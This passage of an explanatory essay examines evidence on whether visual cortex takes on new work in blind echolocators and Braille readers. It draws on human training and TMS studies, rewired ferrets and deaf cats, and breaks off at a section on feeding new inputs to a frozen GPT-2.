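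The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the rise in left V1 and 0.00 to 0.16 for the right. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to two-fifths of the experts' response. In left V1, 7 of the 12 blind trainees and 8 of the 14 sighted trainees showed a rise. If each person had an even chance of showing a rise, 15 or more of the 26 would do so about 28 per cent of the time, so the average depends on how large the rises were, not on how many people had one. Some of the other 11 may have had a small rise that was hidden by noise in their scans.

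The rise in V1 was also not detectably larger in people who improved more. This does not support the idea that V1 was responsible for the improvement, but it does not show that V1 is irrelevant to the skill either, because a study of 26 people will usually miss all but fairly strong correlations.

The similarity between blind and sighted trainees is also less certain than it sounds. In left V1, the two groups' rises differed by about 0.015, but the confidence interval around that difference extends about 0.18 in each direction, almost twice the size of the rise itself, so one group could have contributed nearly all of the rise. If the rises varied equally within both groups, neither group's rise in left V1 would have been significant alone. The claim that training changes V1 in sighted people therefore depends heavily on pooling them with the blind trainees.

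Finally, nobody scanned an untrained group twice. People may be calmer and know the task better in a second scan. Subtracting one kind of recording from another should cancel these general effects, but not extra attention to echoes, which the trainees had just spent ten weeks learning to use. Norman and colleagues think attention is the most likely reason parietal areas responded more to sound in general after training. To separate attention from a change in V1, researchers would need a comparison group that learned to listen closely to echoes without learning to perceive space from them, which may be hard to arrange.

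### Grey matter

The researchers also used structural scans to estimate the density of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies. Density in right A1 rose from 0.406 to 0.416 in the blind trainees, increasing in 10 of the 12, and did not change detectably in the sighted trainees. In the sighted trainees, density increased elsewhere, including in a patch right beside A1. Density in V1 did not change detectably in either group.

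The clearest structural change was in the part of the brain that already handled sound. Animal studies suggest that learning adds dendritic spines, the small projections on which neurons receive many of their signals, but a scan of a living person cannot show them, so it is hard to say what the change consists of. Because the groups differed, Norman and colleagues warn that similar responses in V1 may have come about in different ways. The evidence for the group difference is also modest (p = 0.032, again with several areas tested).

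### Practice or loss of sight

Thaler told Scientific American that researchers had traditionally thought such plasticity required sensory loss. The results from the two sighted controls in the 2011 scans seemed to fit this view, but those men also lacked the experts' practice at echolocation. If V1 begins to respond to echoes in sighted people after 40 to 60 hours of lessons, the controls' results may be due to their lack of practice rather than their sight.

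The same reasoning applies to the blind controls from 2023, because a group that included them became more like the experts after practising. Ten weeks of practice still doesn't explain four-fifths of the experts' response. More practice could explain the rest, since an hour of echolocation a day for ten years is about 3,650 hours. Other possible explanations are total blindness, which was much more common among the experts than the trainees, and a brain unusually suited to echolocation from the start.

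Other experiments suggest that losing visual input does matter. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 47 sighted adults to wear a blindfold either continuously for five days or only during lessons and tests. Every day, both groups had four to six hours of Braille instruction and played games by touch for two hours. The researchers scanned 32 of the participants on days 1, 3, 5 and 6 while brushing their fingers with a loofah. On day 5, an occipital region that included the calcarine sulcus responded more in the continuously blindfolded group. This difference was absent on days 1 and 3, and it was gone by day 6, 24 hours after the blindfolds came off.

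The researchers picked out this region because it differed between the groups on day 5, which exaggerates that day's difference and makes the other days look flatter by comparison. A second experiment, with the other 15 volunteers, avoids this problem. On day 5 the researchers disrupted the occipital cortex with magnetic pulses, and the blindfolded group's errors in telling Braille characters apart rose from 21 to 29 per cent. The other group's errors barely changed, and on day 6 the pulses impaired neither group. Merabet and colleagues report a significant effect in one group and none in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups would be.

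Both groups practised equally, so the continuous blindfold was probably responsible for the difference. Merabet and colleagues compared one group with the other, so any increase that practice had produced in both would have cancelled out. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the echolocation study, in which sighted people used their eyes as normal between lessons. Practice and loss of sight may each contribute. In the earlier experiment with an ultrasonic device that Thaler and colleagues describe, trained participants blind from early in life showed raised activity in visual areas, while sighted ones showed no detectable rise.

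In *Activation of human visual area V6 during egocentric navigation*, Aggius-Vella, Chebat and colleagues (2023) tested a similar device, the EyeCane, which turns the distance to a surface into a tone that gets lower as the surface gets farther away. They gave nine people who had been blind from birth three two-hour lessons over three days. V6 is a visual area near the top of the occipital lobe. In sighted people, it responds to the visual motion produced by moving through a scene. Before the lessons, V6 was no more active when the blind participants steered through a virtual maze than when they heard scrambled tones unrelated to their movements. Afterwards, right V6 was more active in the maze, including a maze they had not practised. Left V6 and A1 showed no such change. The 14 sighted participants could see the maze and had no training, although Norman and colleagues describe both groups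 as trained.

V6 may have become active after the lessons because the participants were now navigating, without any change in the area itself. Before the lessons, the maze tones may have meant little more to them than the scrambled ones, so comparing the two conditions would have shown little difference in brain activity. Afterwards, they could find their way with the maze tones but not with the scrambled ones.

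Maidenbaum, Chebat and Amedi (2018), in *Human Navigation Without and With Vision*, reported that EyeCane training also affected V1. In both congenitally blind people and blindfolded sighted people, the part of V1 that handles peripheral vision distinguished navigation from the control condition only after training. Norman and colleagues point out that the V1 signal in the sighted participants did not rise above zero even after training. A change from −0.10 to 0, for instance, would count as an increase, but it could mean that listening suppressed V1 less than before. In the echolocation study, the comparison with silence ruled out this possibility for left V1.

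Two longer studies followed sighted people as they learned Braille. Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues (2016), in *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, scanned sighted adults who took a nine-month course. According to a summary in *Editorial Special Issue*, reading by touch began to activate their visual cortex, including the visual word form area, which responds to written words, and disrupting that area with magnetic pulses made them read less accurately. Gaca, Olszewska and colleagues (2025), in *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains*, followed 17 sighted students through a seven-month course. The students' visual word form area responded to Braille they saw after one week and to Braille they touched after six weeks. The response was still present three months after the course ended, whereas the one Merabet and colleagues found disappeared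 a day after they removed the blindfolds.

Sight therefore does not prevent a lasting response to touch in at least one visual area. But that area lies well beyond V1 and was already involved in reading. These students had also learned what Braille letters look like, so they may have pictured the dots as they felt them.

### Inputs that already exist

Merabet and colleagues argue that a response appearing within five days and disappearing within one probably uses connections that already existed. Adults are unlikely to grow new long-distance connections and lose them so quickly. More likely, visual input normally suppresses signals from touch, and the blindfold removed the suppression. In the model y = f(g_v·v + g_a·a), with touch as the second input, this would be amplification.

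Ten weeks of training is long enough for neurons to form new local connections, so the echolocation study does not by itself show that the route into visual cortex existed beforehand. But anatomical evidence makes this plausible. *Structural reorganization of the early visual cortex following Braille training* cites animal studies that traced direct connections from auditory and touch areas to early visual areas. These connections are denser in the part that handles peripheral vision, where sighted Braille learners also showed structural changes.

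Evidence suggests that sound reaches these areas in people too. *Decoding Natural Sounds in Early "Visual" Cortex of Congenitally Blind Individuals* (2020) identified which kind of natural sound a person was hearing from activity patterns in their early visual cortex. Earlier work had done the same in blindfolded sighted people. Decoding can succeed even when overall activity does not rise, because sounds may raise activity in some voxels and lower it in others. V1 in a sighted control could therefore have been receiving information about sound even though the published map showed no activity there.

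In a conference abstract, *Spatialized Virtual Sound Objects Induce Retinotopy-Like Organization in Primary Visual Cortex*, Akcan, Önen and Pamir (2026) report scanning three sighted people after a brief period of blindfolding and ten minutes of practice. The participants heard two-second sounds, made of alternating low and high tones, from 19 virtual positions spread over 180° in front of them. The researchers used the responses to draw the borders of V1. These substantially matched the borders drawn from each person's responses to images. With sounds that carried no spatial information, the researchers either could not draw the borders or found a weaker match.

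If the result holds up, neither blindness nor years of practice is necessary for a map of sound positions in V1. Three people are enough to show that this can happen, if the measurements are reliable, but too few to estimate well how common it is. Even if all three had clear maps, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who have one would extend down to 29 per cent. The abstract gives no figures for the strength of the match and describes no scan before the ten minutes of practice, so the practice may have had no effect on the maps.

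The sounds also came from the 19 positions in sequence, so listeners could have shifted their attention, or their eyes behind closed lids, from one position to the next. Sighted people can also easily picture a place they hear. The 2019 scans of echolocators included ordinary sounds from eight positions, but none of the ten men who did not echolocate showed a map for them. These three people may have shown one because of the richer sounds, the additional positions or the blindfold, but a larger study would be needed to determine which.

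Even if the connections are old, V1 could respond more strongly without having changed itself. In the model, y can rise while g_a and f stay the same, because a can grow. After ten weeks of lessons, auditory areas may extract more from an echo and so send V1 a stronger signal. The changes in A1 are compatible with this. To rule it out, researchers would have to measure the signal reaching V1 as well as V1's response, and an fMRI contrast measures only the response.

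It is also unclear whether long-term blindness works through the same connections. Merabet and colleagues suggest that losing sight may quickly release existing inputs, and that new connections may then grow more slowly if the loss continues. In that case, the small response in trainees and the large one in experts would have partly different causes, and scans taken ten weeks apart could reveal only the release of existing inputs. None of these training studies tested whether V1 picks out the same features of its input before and after practice, so they don't show whether f changes.

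## Whether the recruited cortex does necessary work, and whether the work is new

To find out whether visual cortex contributes to what a blind person hears or feels, researchers have to interfere with it. In people they usually do this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the scalp gives off brief magnetic pulses that disturb the neurons beneath it. Merabet and colleagues used TMS on their blindfolded volunteers.

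### Disrupting the visual cortex of blind readers

In 1997, Cohen and colleagues applied TMS to people blind from an early age while they identified Braille or embossed Roman letters by touch. Pulses over the occipital cortex caused errors in both tasks and distorted what the readers felt, but had no effect on touch in sighted people. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, pulses over the occipital pole, at the back of the brain, doubled Braille errors compared with pulses fired into the air. The review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes similar experiments in which occipital TMS made early-blind people worse at verbal memory and at locating sounds, which is the closest of these tasks to echolocation.

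In all of these studies, the effect of the pulses spreads beyond the area under the coil. Neurons there send signals along their axons, and these can disturb distant areas that may be the ones the task depends on. Makin and Krakauer therefore regard the evidence about V1 itself as inconclusive. Comparing blind people with sighted controls does not rule out this explanation. If blindness strengthens the connections between occipital cortex and the areas that handle touch, the effect will spread further along them in blind people, and could impair reading only in that group even if occipital cortex took no part in it.

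Makin and Krakauer are also suspicious because Cohen's pulses disrupted Braille reading more over occipital cortex than over the part of somatosensory cortex (S1) that receives touch from the reading hand. They argue that visual cortex should not matter more to touch than S1 does. This seems a weaker point, since the size of a TMS effect also depends on how deep the target lies and how well the coil sits over it. Their better argument is that Cohen's readers may have felt the dots well enough but had trouble with the letters. Amedi, Floel and colleagues (2004) showed in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing* that the pulses can disturb language in blind people. Trouble with language would not explain the errors in locating sounds, though.

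Brain damage provides evidence that does not depend on TMS. The same review describes a blind, expert Braille reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. A stroke does not send disruptive signals to other areas as TMS does, but it can cut nerve fibres that only pass through the damaged region, and her damage extended beyond V1. The review also mentions a blind man who had difficulty reading Braille during visual hallucinations and recovered when they stopped. Perhaps the hallucinations and the reading were competing for the same cortex.

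TMS can also produce sensations. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), sighted people who received single pulses over the occipital cortex saw only phosphenes, brief flashes of light. Some blind Braille readers instead felt touches on their fingers, and the finger depended on where the pulse landed. The rest of the brain evidently treated at least some activity that began in occipital cortex as touch. Activity spreading to S1 along an orderly set of connections could also explain this, but those connections would have to be much more effective in the blind readers than in the sighted people.

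Occipital cortex may also contribute to touch in sighted people. The reviewers of the Braille-training study by Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues pointed to evidence of this in experiments from 1999 and 2004. If it does, blindness may enlarge an existing contribution.

### A response that seems to do nothing

The case of a man known as S shows why a scan cannot replace these tests. S had normal sight until he was about six, when disease clouded his corneas. He can still read highly magnified print, and he reads Braille at 110 words a minute. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *In a case of longstanding low vision regions of visual cortex*, confirmed an earlier finding that the part of his V1 for the centre of gaze responds more to touch than to visual patterns. More peripheral parts respond more to vision, as all parts of V1 did in three sighted controls.

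The researchers then gave S and the controls four pulses in quick succession as each letter appeared, either as raised pins under a finger or on a screen. Pulses over the occipital pole, where the touch response was, impaired S's sense of touch no more than they impaired the controls'. Pulses over S1 did impair touch, so the method could produce a deficit. Surprisingly, pulses over the occipital pole impaired S's vision more than pulses over any other site tested. The scan had marked this region as a touch area because it responded more to touch than to vision, but the region may have been processing visual signals all along.

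Silson and colleagues conclude that the touch response comes from old connections unmasked by the loss of vision, and that it has no effect on behaviour. Their experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each condition had 30 test trials, and the letters were set so that people got about 71 per cent right without pulses. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is therefore about 12 percentage points. If the pulses had doubled S's errors, his accuracy would have fallen from 71 to 42 per cent, and a simple comparison would have detected the drop only about two times in three.

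S also kept some sight, which may have limited how far his visual cortex took on other functions. The age at which a person goes blind matters as well. Silson and colleagues note that in Cohen's studies, occipital TMS had little effect on Braille reading in people who lost their sight after about 14. If the same were true of echolocation, V1 might be necessary for it in EB, who lost his eyes as a baby, but not in LB, who went blind at 14, even though echoes activated calcarine cortex in both.

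Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a person who echolocates with clicks, either with TMS or after brain damage. The closest evidence is the finding in *Visual sensory stimulation interferes with people’s ability to echolocate object size*. Light and echoes might compete for V1, but light could also distract people or compete with echoes in a later area. The recent study by García-Lázaro and Teng recorded electrical activity from the scalps of four blind experts. This method tracks the brain's response on a much finer timescale than fMRI but, like fMRI, measures activity without interfering with it.

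A good test would apply pulses to V1 in one hemisphere at a time, because each hemisphere's V1 handles the opposite side of space. If V1 does necessary work in echolocation, pulses over the left V1 should make an expert worse at judging echoes from the right than echoes from the left. Pulses that merely distracted the expert would impair judgments on both sides equally. Having the expert also locate ordinary sounds during the pulses would show whether any deficit was specific to echoes.

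### Light in the auditory cortex of ferrets

In animals, researchers can choose what input an area gets, which removes the doubt about whether the input is new. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut the fibres that bring sound signals to the medial geniculate nucleus, the relay that supplies primary auditory cortex (A1), and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the usual destinations of fibres from the eye. Some fibres from the eye then grew into the medial geniculate nucleus. The researchers left its connections to A1 intact, so A1 developed while receiving signals from the eyes along its usual input route.

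Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles and photographed the exposed cortex, where active tissue reflects slightly less light. In normal V1, neurons that prefer the same angle lie together in patches, and at some points patches for all the angles meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired ferrets had developed a map with this layout in A1. In two normal ferrets, none of the patterns produced a visual signal in A1.

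| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual map |
| Sharpness of cells' preference for an angle | similar to rewired A1 | similar to V1 | – |
| Clusters of cells linked to one injected spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The last row comes from injecting a tracer that travels back along axons to show which cells connect to a given spot. In V1, sideways connections within the cortex normally link patches that respond most strongly to the same angle. The sideways connections in rewired A1 had become more like those of V1, although the clusters were larger and less regularly spaced. The input had evidently altered A1's local wiring as well as the signals passing through it.

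Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then asked whether the ferrets could use these signals. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When a light appeared on the rewired side, the ferrets went left, treating it as a light even though auditory cortex was processing it.

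To check that the signal travelled through A1, the researchers damaged parts of the brain in turn. As Makin and Krakauer recount, destroying the usual visual relay to the cortex made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired A1 greatly reduced the ferrets' ability to detect light on the affected side, but not their ability to detect sound. Studies of echolocation lack this evidence: a new input, a response with a structure that the area does not normally have, and a loss of behaviour when the area is destroyed.

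Makin and Krakauer accept the first two points but question the third. Detecting a light does not require information about angles, so the experiment does not show that the ferrets used the angle map. In their view, A1 performed a generic operation, signal detection, on an unusual input. However, the ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired pathway, although less sharply than with normal vision. That takes more than detecting a light, but it still does not require neurons tuned to particular angles.

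Whether the ferrets' A1 performed a new computation depends on how finely one describes it. A1 and V1 both receive an orderly array of signals and amplify some of them, and in both areas neighbouring cells inhibit each other. If that is the function f in y = f(g_v·v + g_a·a), the ferrets' A1 applied its old computation to a new input. If f is "respond most to stripes at 45°", A1 had acquired a new one. Von Melchner and colleagues preferred the first description in their paper, suggesting that all primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the input. Sur emphasised to Reuters that other areas could in principle take over the function of visual cortex (reported in Bioprocess Online, 2000). Both remarks fit the results. But the sideways connections in A1 had changed, so the finer description reflects a physical difference in the circuit.

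It is unclear how far this applies to blind people. The ferrets needed surgery at birth to reroute the fibres, and nothing comparable happens to people who lose their sight as adults. A1 also resembles V1 in its basic layout, and Makin and Krakauer ask whether prefrontal cortex, which lacks that layout, would have done the same with input from the eyes.

### Cooling the auditory cortex of deaf cats

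Deaf cats are a more natural case, because researchers don't reroute any fibres. They can also switch off a patch of a cat's cortex by cooling it and restore it by letting it warm up, so each animal serves as its own control.

Makin and Krakauer describe two such studies. In 2010, Lomber and colleagues compared three deaf and three hearing cats on a range of visual tasks. The deaf cats did better only at locating objects far out to the side and at detecting motion. Cooling the posterior auditory field, which normally helps cats locate sounds, removed the advantage in locating objects. Cooling another auditory area, the dorsal zone, removed the advantage in detecting motion. In both cases the deaf cats fell to about the level of the hearing cats. The cooling did not impair the hearing cats' vision.

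In 2011, Meredith and colleagues studied cats deafened eight days after birth and cooled one side of the brain at a time. Before cooling, deaf and hearing cats located visual targets equally well. The table shows what they could no longer do on the side opposite the cooling.

| Area cooled | Hearing cats | Deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| FAES (an auditory area that helps locate sounds) | could not locate sounds | could not locate sights |
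| A1 | could not locate sounds | no visual deficit |
| PMLS (a visual area) | could not locate sights | could not locate sights |

The first row is good evidence that the same computation was applied to another input. FAES was necessary for locating sounds in hearing cats and lights in deaf cats. The visual input may not have been entirely new, because some FAES neurons in hearing cats also responded to light, and their visual properties were similar to those in deaf cats. Deaf cats had more of these neurons. In the model, f seems to have stayed the same while g_v, the gain on visual input, rose from a small starting value.

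A1 contributed nothing measurable to vision in deaf cats. Since V1 is the visual counterpart of A1, this is some reason to doubt that V1 does necessary work in echolocation. Makin and Krakauer take the results to mean that primary areas are too specialised to serve another sense, and that only higher areas, which already handle more abstract information, can.

They also infer from the third row that auditory cortex cannot substitute for basic visual cortex, because deaf cats still lost their vision when the researchers cooled PMLS. But deaf cats have an intact visual cortex, so auditory areas did not need to take over its work. Cooling it briefly does not show what those areas would have done if it had been missing from birth. The cats were also using an intact sense for its normal function, whereas an echolocator has to extract a spatial layout from sound, and auditory cortex may be less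 suited to that.

Cochlear implants restore the lost input by stimulating the auditory nerve directly. Makin and Krakauer also describe a study by Land and colleagues (2016), who recorded from the dorsal zone in deaf-born and hearing cats that had received implants. The implants activated the area equally in both groups, and in the deaf cats far more neurons responded to the implant than to light, so the area had kept its capacity to process sound. Children born deaf can learn to understand speech with an implant. Early implants work better, but some children gain useful hearing after the age of seven.

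### Comparing patterns in blind and sighted people

Whether the recruited cortex does necessary work is a separate question from whether that work is new. The ferret and cat experiments could address both, but in people the evidence on the second question comes mainly from comparing activity patterns in blind and sighted brains, usually with representational similarity analysis. Researchers measure how much an area's activity patterns differ for every pair of items, such as a dog and a hammer, and put the results in a table. If the same pairs produce similar patterns in two groups of people, the groups' tables will correlate, even if one group heard the items and the other saw them.

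The relative pattern of responses across voxels is more informative than their average. If blindness only doubled every voxel's response to sound, the average would double but the pattern would stay the same. If the area had started to do something else, the pattern should change too.

Mattioni and colleagues (2020) applied the method to ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps sighted people recognise objects. According to Makin and Krakauer's summary, activity patterns there indicated which category of object a person was hearing, in both early-blind and sighted people. The blind group's table for sounds also resembled the sighted group's table for pictures more closely than the sighted group's own table for sounds did. Blindness seems to have made sounds engage an organisation that was already there more strongly.

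However, that region lies well beyond V1. For early visual cortex, the evidence is mostly that natural sounds can be decoded from its activity in blind and sighted people, which doesn't show what the area does with the information.

Experiments on mice raise doubt about whether information about sound reaches visual cortex at all. *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex* attributes the response of visual cortex to sound largely to the animals' behaviour. Sounds prompt mice to move, and movement affects activity in visual cortex. A model that used only the animals' behaviour predicted how the main sound response in visual cortex rose and fell, and removing that component of the activity made it harder to decode which sound a mouse had heard. People in a scanner keep their heads still, but different sounds may still affect their eye movements or attention differently.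 A decoder could then distinguish the sounds without any signal travelling from auditory to visual cortex.

The 2025 preprint *Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans* used words, a harder test of the idea that visual cortex keeps its old function. In a scanner, congenitally blind and sighted people read or heard 20 nouns for concrete things and judged either physical properties, such as whether the thing was round, or conceptual ones, such as whether it was living. In both groups, activity patterns in visual cortex followed the things' physical similarity, not their conceptual similarity. A blind person's table of similarities between patterns correlated about as well with sighted people's tables as with those of other blind people. The preprint's explanation is that, with or without sight, higher areas send information about an object's appearance back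 to visual cortex for use in imagery and prediction.

The reviewers for eLife, which published the preprint with its reviews, thought the study valuable but the evidence incomplete. The most important objection for the primary visual cortex (V1) was that the effect of physical similarity was visible there in blind people but not in sighted people. The groups were similar further forward, in the areas next to V1. A direct whole-brain comparison of the groups found no significant difference, but one reviewer thought the study was probably too small to detect one.

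Other objections concern the method. The effect appeared with written words but not spoken ones, so it might reflect the words' length or spelling. Participants pressed buttons to answer questions such as whether an object was elongated, and objects with similar shapes would have led to similar button presses. Volunteers had rated the similarity of only 30 of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 nouns. Nine of the 20 blind participants could perceive light and two could perceive contours, which may have preserved some of the normal organisation of their visual cortex.

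Two groups can have the same pattern in an area because the area performs the same operation in both, or because it receives the same kind of already sorted information from elsewhere. The preprint proposes the second explanation, in which higher areas sort the information and send the results back. If that is right, even a better-controlled version of this experiment would reveal little about what V1 itself computes.

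### Pluripotent, metamodal or unchanged

Researchers who know this evidence still disagree about how to interpret it. Marina Bedny argued in 2017 that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that an area can take on any of a wide range of unrelated functions. V1 receives input from the eyes in sighted people and becomes visual, but in people born blind it may become involved in language or mathematics.

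The case for this rests on tasks that have little to do with space or shape. In blind people, visual cortex responds more to sentences with certain kinds of difficult grammar, and responds when they solve equations. Activity in V1 also correlates with how well they remember words, and Amedi and colleagues found that occipital TMS interferes with verbal processing. Together, these findings suggest that visual cortex does some linguistic work. Grammar has no obvious counterpart in a computation that compares light at neighbouring points, so if V1 does process grammar, f must have changed.

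The semantic preprint was presented as a challenge to this view, but it did not test the responses on which Bedny's argument mainly depends, as one of its reviewers objected. Bedny had not predicted that blind people would represent the physical similarity of objects differently. Visual cortex could keep some information about shape and still come to process grammar.

Feedback is harder to rule out. Difficult sentences demand more attention and memory than easy ones, and the areas that supply attention and memory may send signals to V1 whatever the task. Evidence for such signals comes from people whose central retina has degenerated, which leaves part of V1 without its usual input. *Visual maps and adult cortical plasticity* (Wandell, 2026), a draft of a talk, describes scans in which Masuda and colleagues found that this part responded to touches and sounds when people had to say whether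 each item matched the one before, but not when they perceived the same items passively. The same feedback may reach V1 in sighted people but be hidden by the much stronger signal from the eyes. Wandell adds that early results from blind people look similar.

This could also explain some of the response to echoes. In the main scans of echolocators, people had to name an object or a route, and recordings with echoes gave them more to work on than recordings without. A simple check would be to play experts the same recordings while they rested or did an unrelated task. If the V1 response disappeared, the original response was probably feedback from the task. Feedback can be specific, and could even carry a map of where the echoes came from, so this explanation is compatible with the maps that Norman and Thaler found.

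According to the metamodal view, an area is defined by its task or operation and accepts input from any suitable sense. This explains the cats well. It also explains why the extrastriate body area, which responds to the sight of bodies, responds in blind people to body shapes that they feel or that a device converts into sound. The occipital place area seems to do the same job for routes heard in echoes as for scenes that sighted people see. Norman and Thaler took their 2023 results to support organisation by task.

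The view makes less definite predictions about V1, because "spatial processing" describes what V1 does with light and could describe almost anything it might do with echoes. A testable claim has to be about particular features. For instance, V1 neurons respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, and the sighted trainees in the ten-week study learned to judge the tilt of a board from its echoes. Researchers could show these trainees tilted lines, then play them echoes from tilted boards, and see whether the same voxels distinguished the same angles. Sighted echolocators are better suited to this test than blind experts, who can't see the lines.

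Makin and Krakauer agree with much of the metamodal view, including that higher areas perform operations that do not depend on which sense supplies the input. But they see nothing new in this, since these areas could process the other input all along. They reject the pluripotent view entirely. On their account, genes and early development create a structure that limits what an area can ever do, and experience adjusts the strength of what is already present.

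Their case draws on much more than evidence from blindness. When researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that handled one whisker, neighbouring patches appeared to take the whisker over. Zeiger and colleagues (2021) followed individual neurons and found that none had newly started responding to that whisker. Neurons that already responded to it a little came to respond more, but only if the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one. Similarly, people who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere around birth may process language on the right, but scans of typical people show that the right side already takes part in language.

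Makin and Krakauer also show how an ordinary way of mapping the cortex can create the appearance of a takeover. A "winner-takes-all" map labels each patch of cortex with whichever input activates it most. Suppose a patch responds at 0.5 to the index finger, 0.4 to the middle finger and 0.3 to the thumb. It is labelled as index finger. If an anaesthetic then numbs the index finger, the label changes to middle finger, although the patch's response to the middle finger is still 0.4. Wesselink and colleagues (2022) produced the same apparent takeover from scans made before any anaesthetic by leaving one finger out of the comparison.

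They regard the recovery of sight as perhaps their most striking evidence. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had had them from birth. The children could see something immediately and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. This would be hard to explain if their visual cortex had become a touch or language area. Wandell describes Mike May, who lost nearly all his sight at three and regained a clear image in one eye 43 years later. Scans showed that his basic retinotopic map was still in place.

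May never regained normal sight, however. Years after the operation he still could not see fine detail, and the part of his visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze gave little coherent signal. Long disuse may explain this, or other functions may have taken over that part. The return of sight also does not show that the cortex did nothing else while he was blind. V1 might process echoes or words while it lacks visual input and stop when that input returns, much as the response to touch in blindfolded volunteers disappeared within a day of removing the blindfold.

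Makin and Krakauer's position could become impossible to refute. Cortex is so densely connected that researchers can nearly always find a trace of any input in a typical brain, and any two computations look alike if they are described generally enough. The rewired ferrets come closest to a counterexample, and to explain them Makin and Krakauer fall back on "signal detection", which nearly any piece of neural tissue could be said to perform. Their position is stronger for adults, in whom nobody has shown anything comparable.

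### Echolocation and the three conditions

Echolocation probably fails the first condition, that the input be new. Connections traced in other animals and the decoding of sounds in sighted people both suggest that sound normally reaches early visual cortex, although the mouse experiments make the decoding evidence less secure. However, new connections could have formed early in life in someone blind from birth, and no scans from that time exist to check this.

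The second condition is that the computation is new, and the evidence on it is thinner than on the other condition about novelty. The clearest finding in V1 is a map of echo positions in some experts. Light produces the same kind of map, so the echo maps fit the same computation better than a new one. They are also consistent with V1 doing no computation at all, since Thaler and colleagues and later researchers could not measure what V1 does to its input and what earlier areas have already done. Nobody has reported a V1 response to echoes that would be unusual in a visual area.

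The third condition, relevance to behaviour, is untested. The TMS experiments on locating sounds make it plausible that occipital cortex helps some early-blind people echolocate. If it does, the studies of deaf cats suggest that the crucial areas may lie beyond V1.

Norman and colleagues are among the few echolocation researchers to have addressed the idea of a structural blueprint. They argue that the rise in V1 in blind and sighted trainees together is hard to reconcile with a sensory cortex organised strictly by modality. They are probably right, but Makin and Krakauer do not claim that the cortex is organised this way. They say that most of it is multisensory, so they would expect a weak input to grow slightly. The result does count against their narrower claim that responses to other senses are mostly confined to higher visual areas. How strongly it does so depends on whether the rise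 is replicated in another group of trainees.

### A stable V1 with changing readers

Recent work has strengthened the case that V1 keeps its layout when it loses its normal input. People with achromatopsia are born without working cones, the receptors that provide colour and fine detail. They see only with rods, which are absent from the very centre of the retina, so the part of V1 that serves the centre gets no input from birth. In 2002, Baseler, Wandell and colleagues reported that this part had begun to respond to neighbouring areas of the retina in three people with the condition. Wandell has now withdrawn that conclusion. Genetic screening had confirmed rod-only vision in just one of the three, and he had not really shown the effect. The other two had some cone function. Better-screened participants in a 2023 study did not show the effect.

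*Hierarchical cortical plasticity in congenital sight impairment* (Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reports a stricter comparison. The researchers used images that stimulate only rods, which temporarily gave people with normal sight the same kind of vision as people with achromatopsia. In the part of V1 that represents the central two degrees of vision, the images produced a reliable map over 25 per cent of the area in people with achromatopsia and 24 per cent in people with normal sight, so a lifetime without input had not led neighbouring inputs to take over the area. The researchers calculated that the data were about three times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

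People with achromatopsia have unsteady eyes, which could hide a faint response in the centre, but those with steadier eyes did not show a greater response there. The structural scans also showed that the cortex in specifically this part of V1 was thicker in 31 people with achromatopsia than in 100 without, a known sign of visual deprivation from birth. Two participants did show some filling-in, which the researchers think may come from an unusual arrangement of rods in their retinas.

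In people with achromatopsia, V1 had kept its map of the visual field, but V3, a later visual area that draws on V1, had changed. More of V3 drew on the part of V1 that handles the region from one to four degrees from the centre of gaze, the most central region that rods cover well. Each point in V3 also drew on a smaller patch of V1, which should give it finer detail. Both changes would help a person make better use of vision that lacks a sharp centre.

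These results concern one kind of visual input replacing another, so they do not rule out a response to echoes in V1. The deprived patch was small, and the people still used the rest of V1 to see. But the results suggest another way for echolocation to improve without much change in V1. The trainees in the ten-week study became much better at judging echoes while their V1 response rose only slightly. If V1 was already receiving a little information about where sounds come from, later areas may have come to use it better. Researchers could look for this by using Maimon-Mor and colleagues' method before and after training to measure which parts of V1 the activity in later areas follows while a person listens to echoes.

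## Giving a trained network a new kind of input

Researchers can freeze a trained network's weights before giving it a new kind of input, so that no component can change its operation. They can also repeat the experiment with random weights to find out how much the earlier training contributed. With a human brain, nobody can hold the wiring of an adult's visual cortex fixed while sending echoes into it, or repeat the experiment on a cortex that has never processed anything.

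### Freezing a network trained on text

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues gave images, proteins and strings of bits to GPT-2, a language model trained on text. They froze its attention and feedforward layers, which do nearly all of its computing. A new input layer turned each small patch of a photograph into a vector of the length GPT-2 uses, and a new output layer turned the final vector into a category. Both new layers worked on one position at a time, so only the frozen attention heads could combine information from different parts of a photograph.

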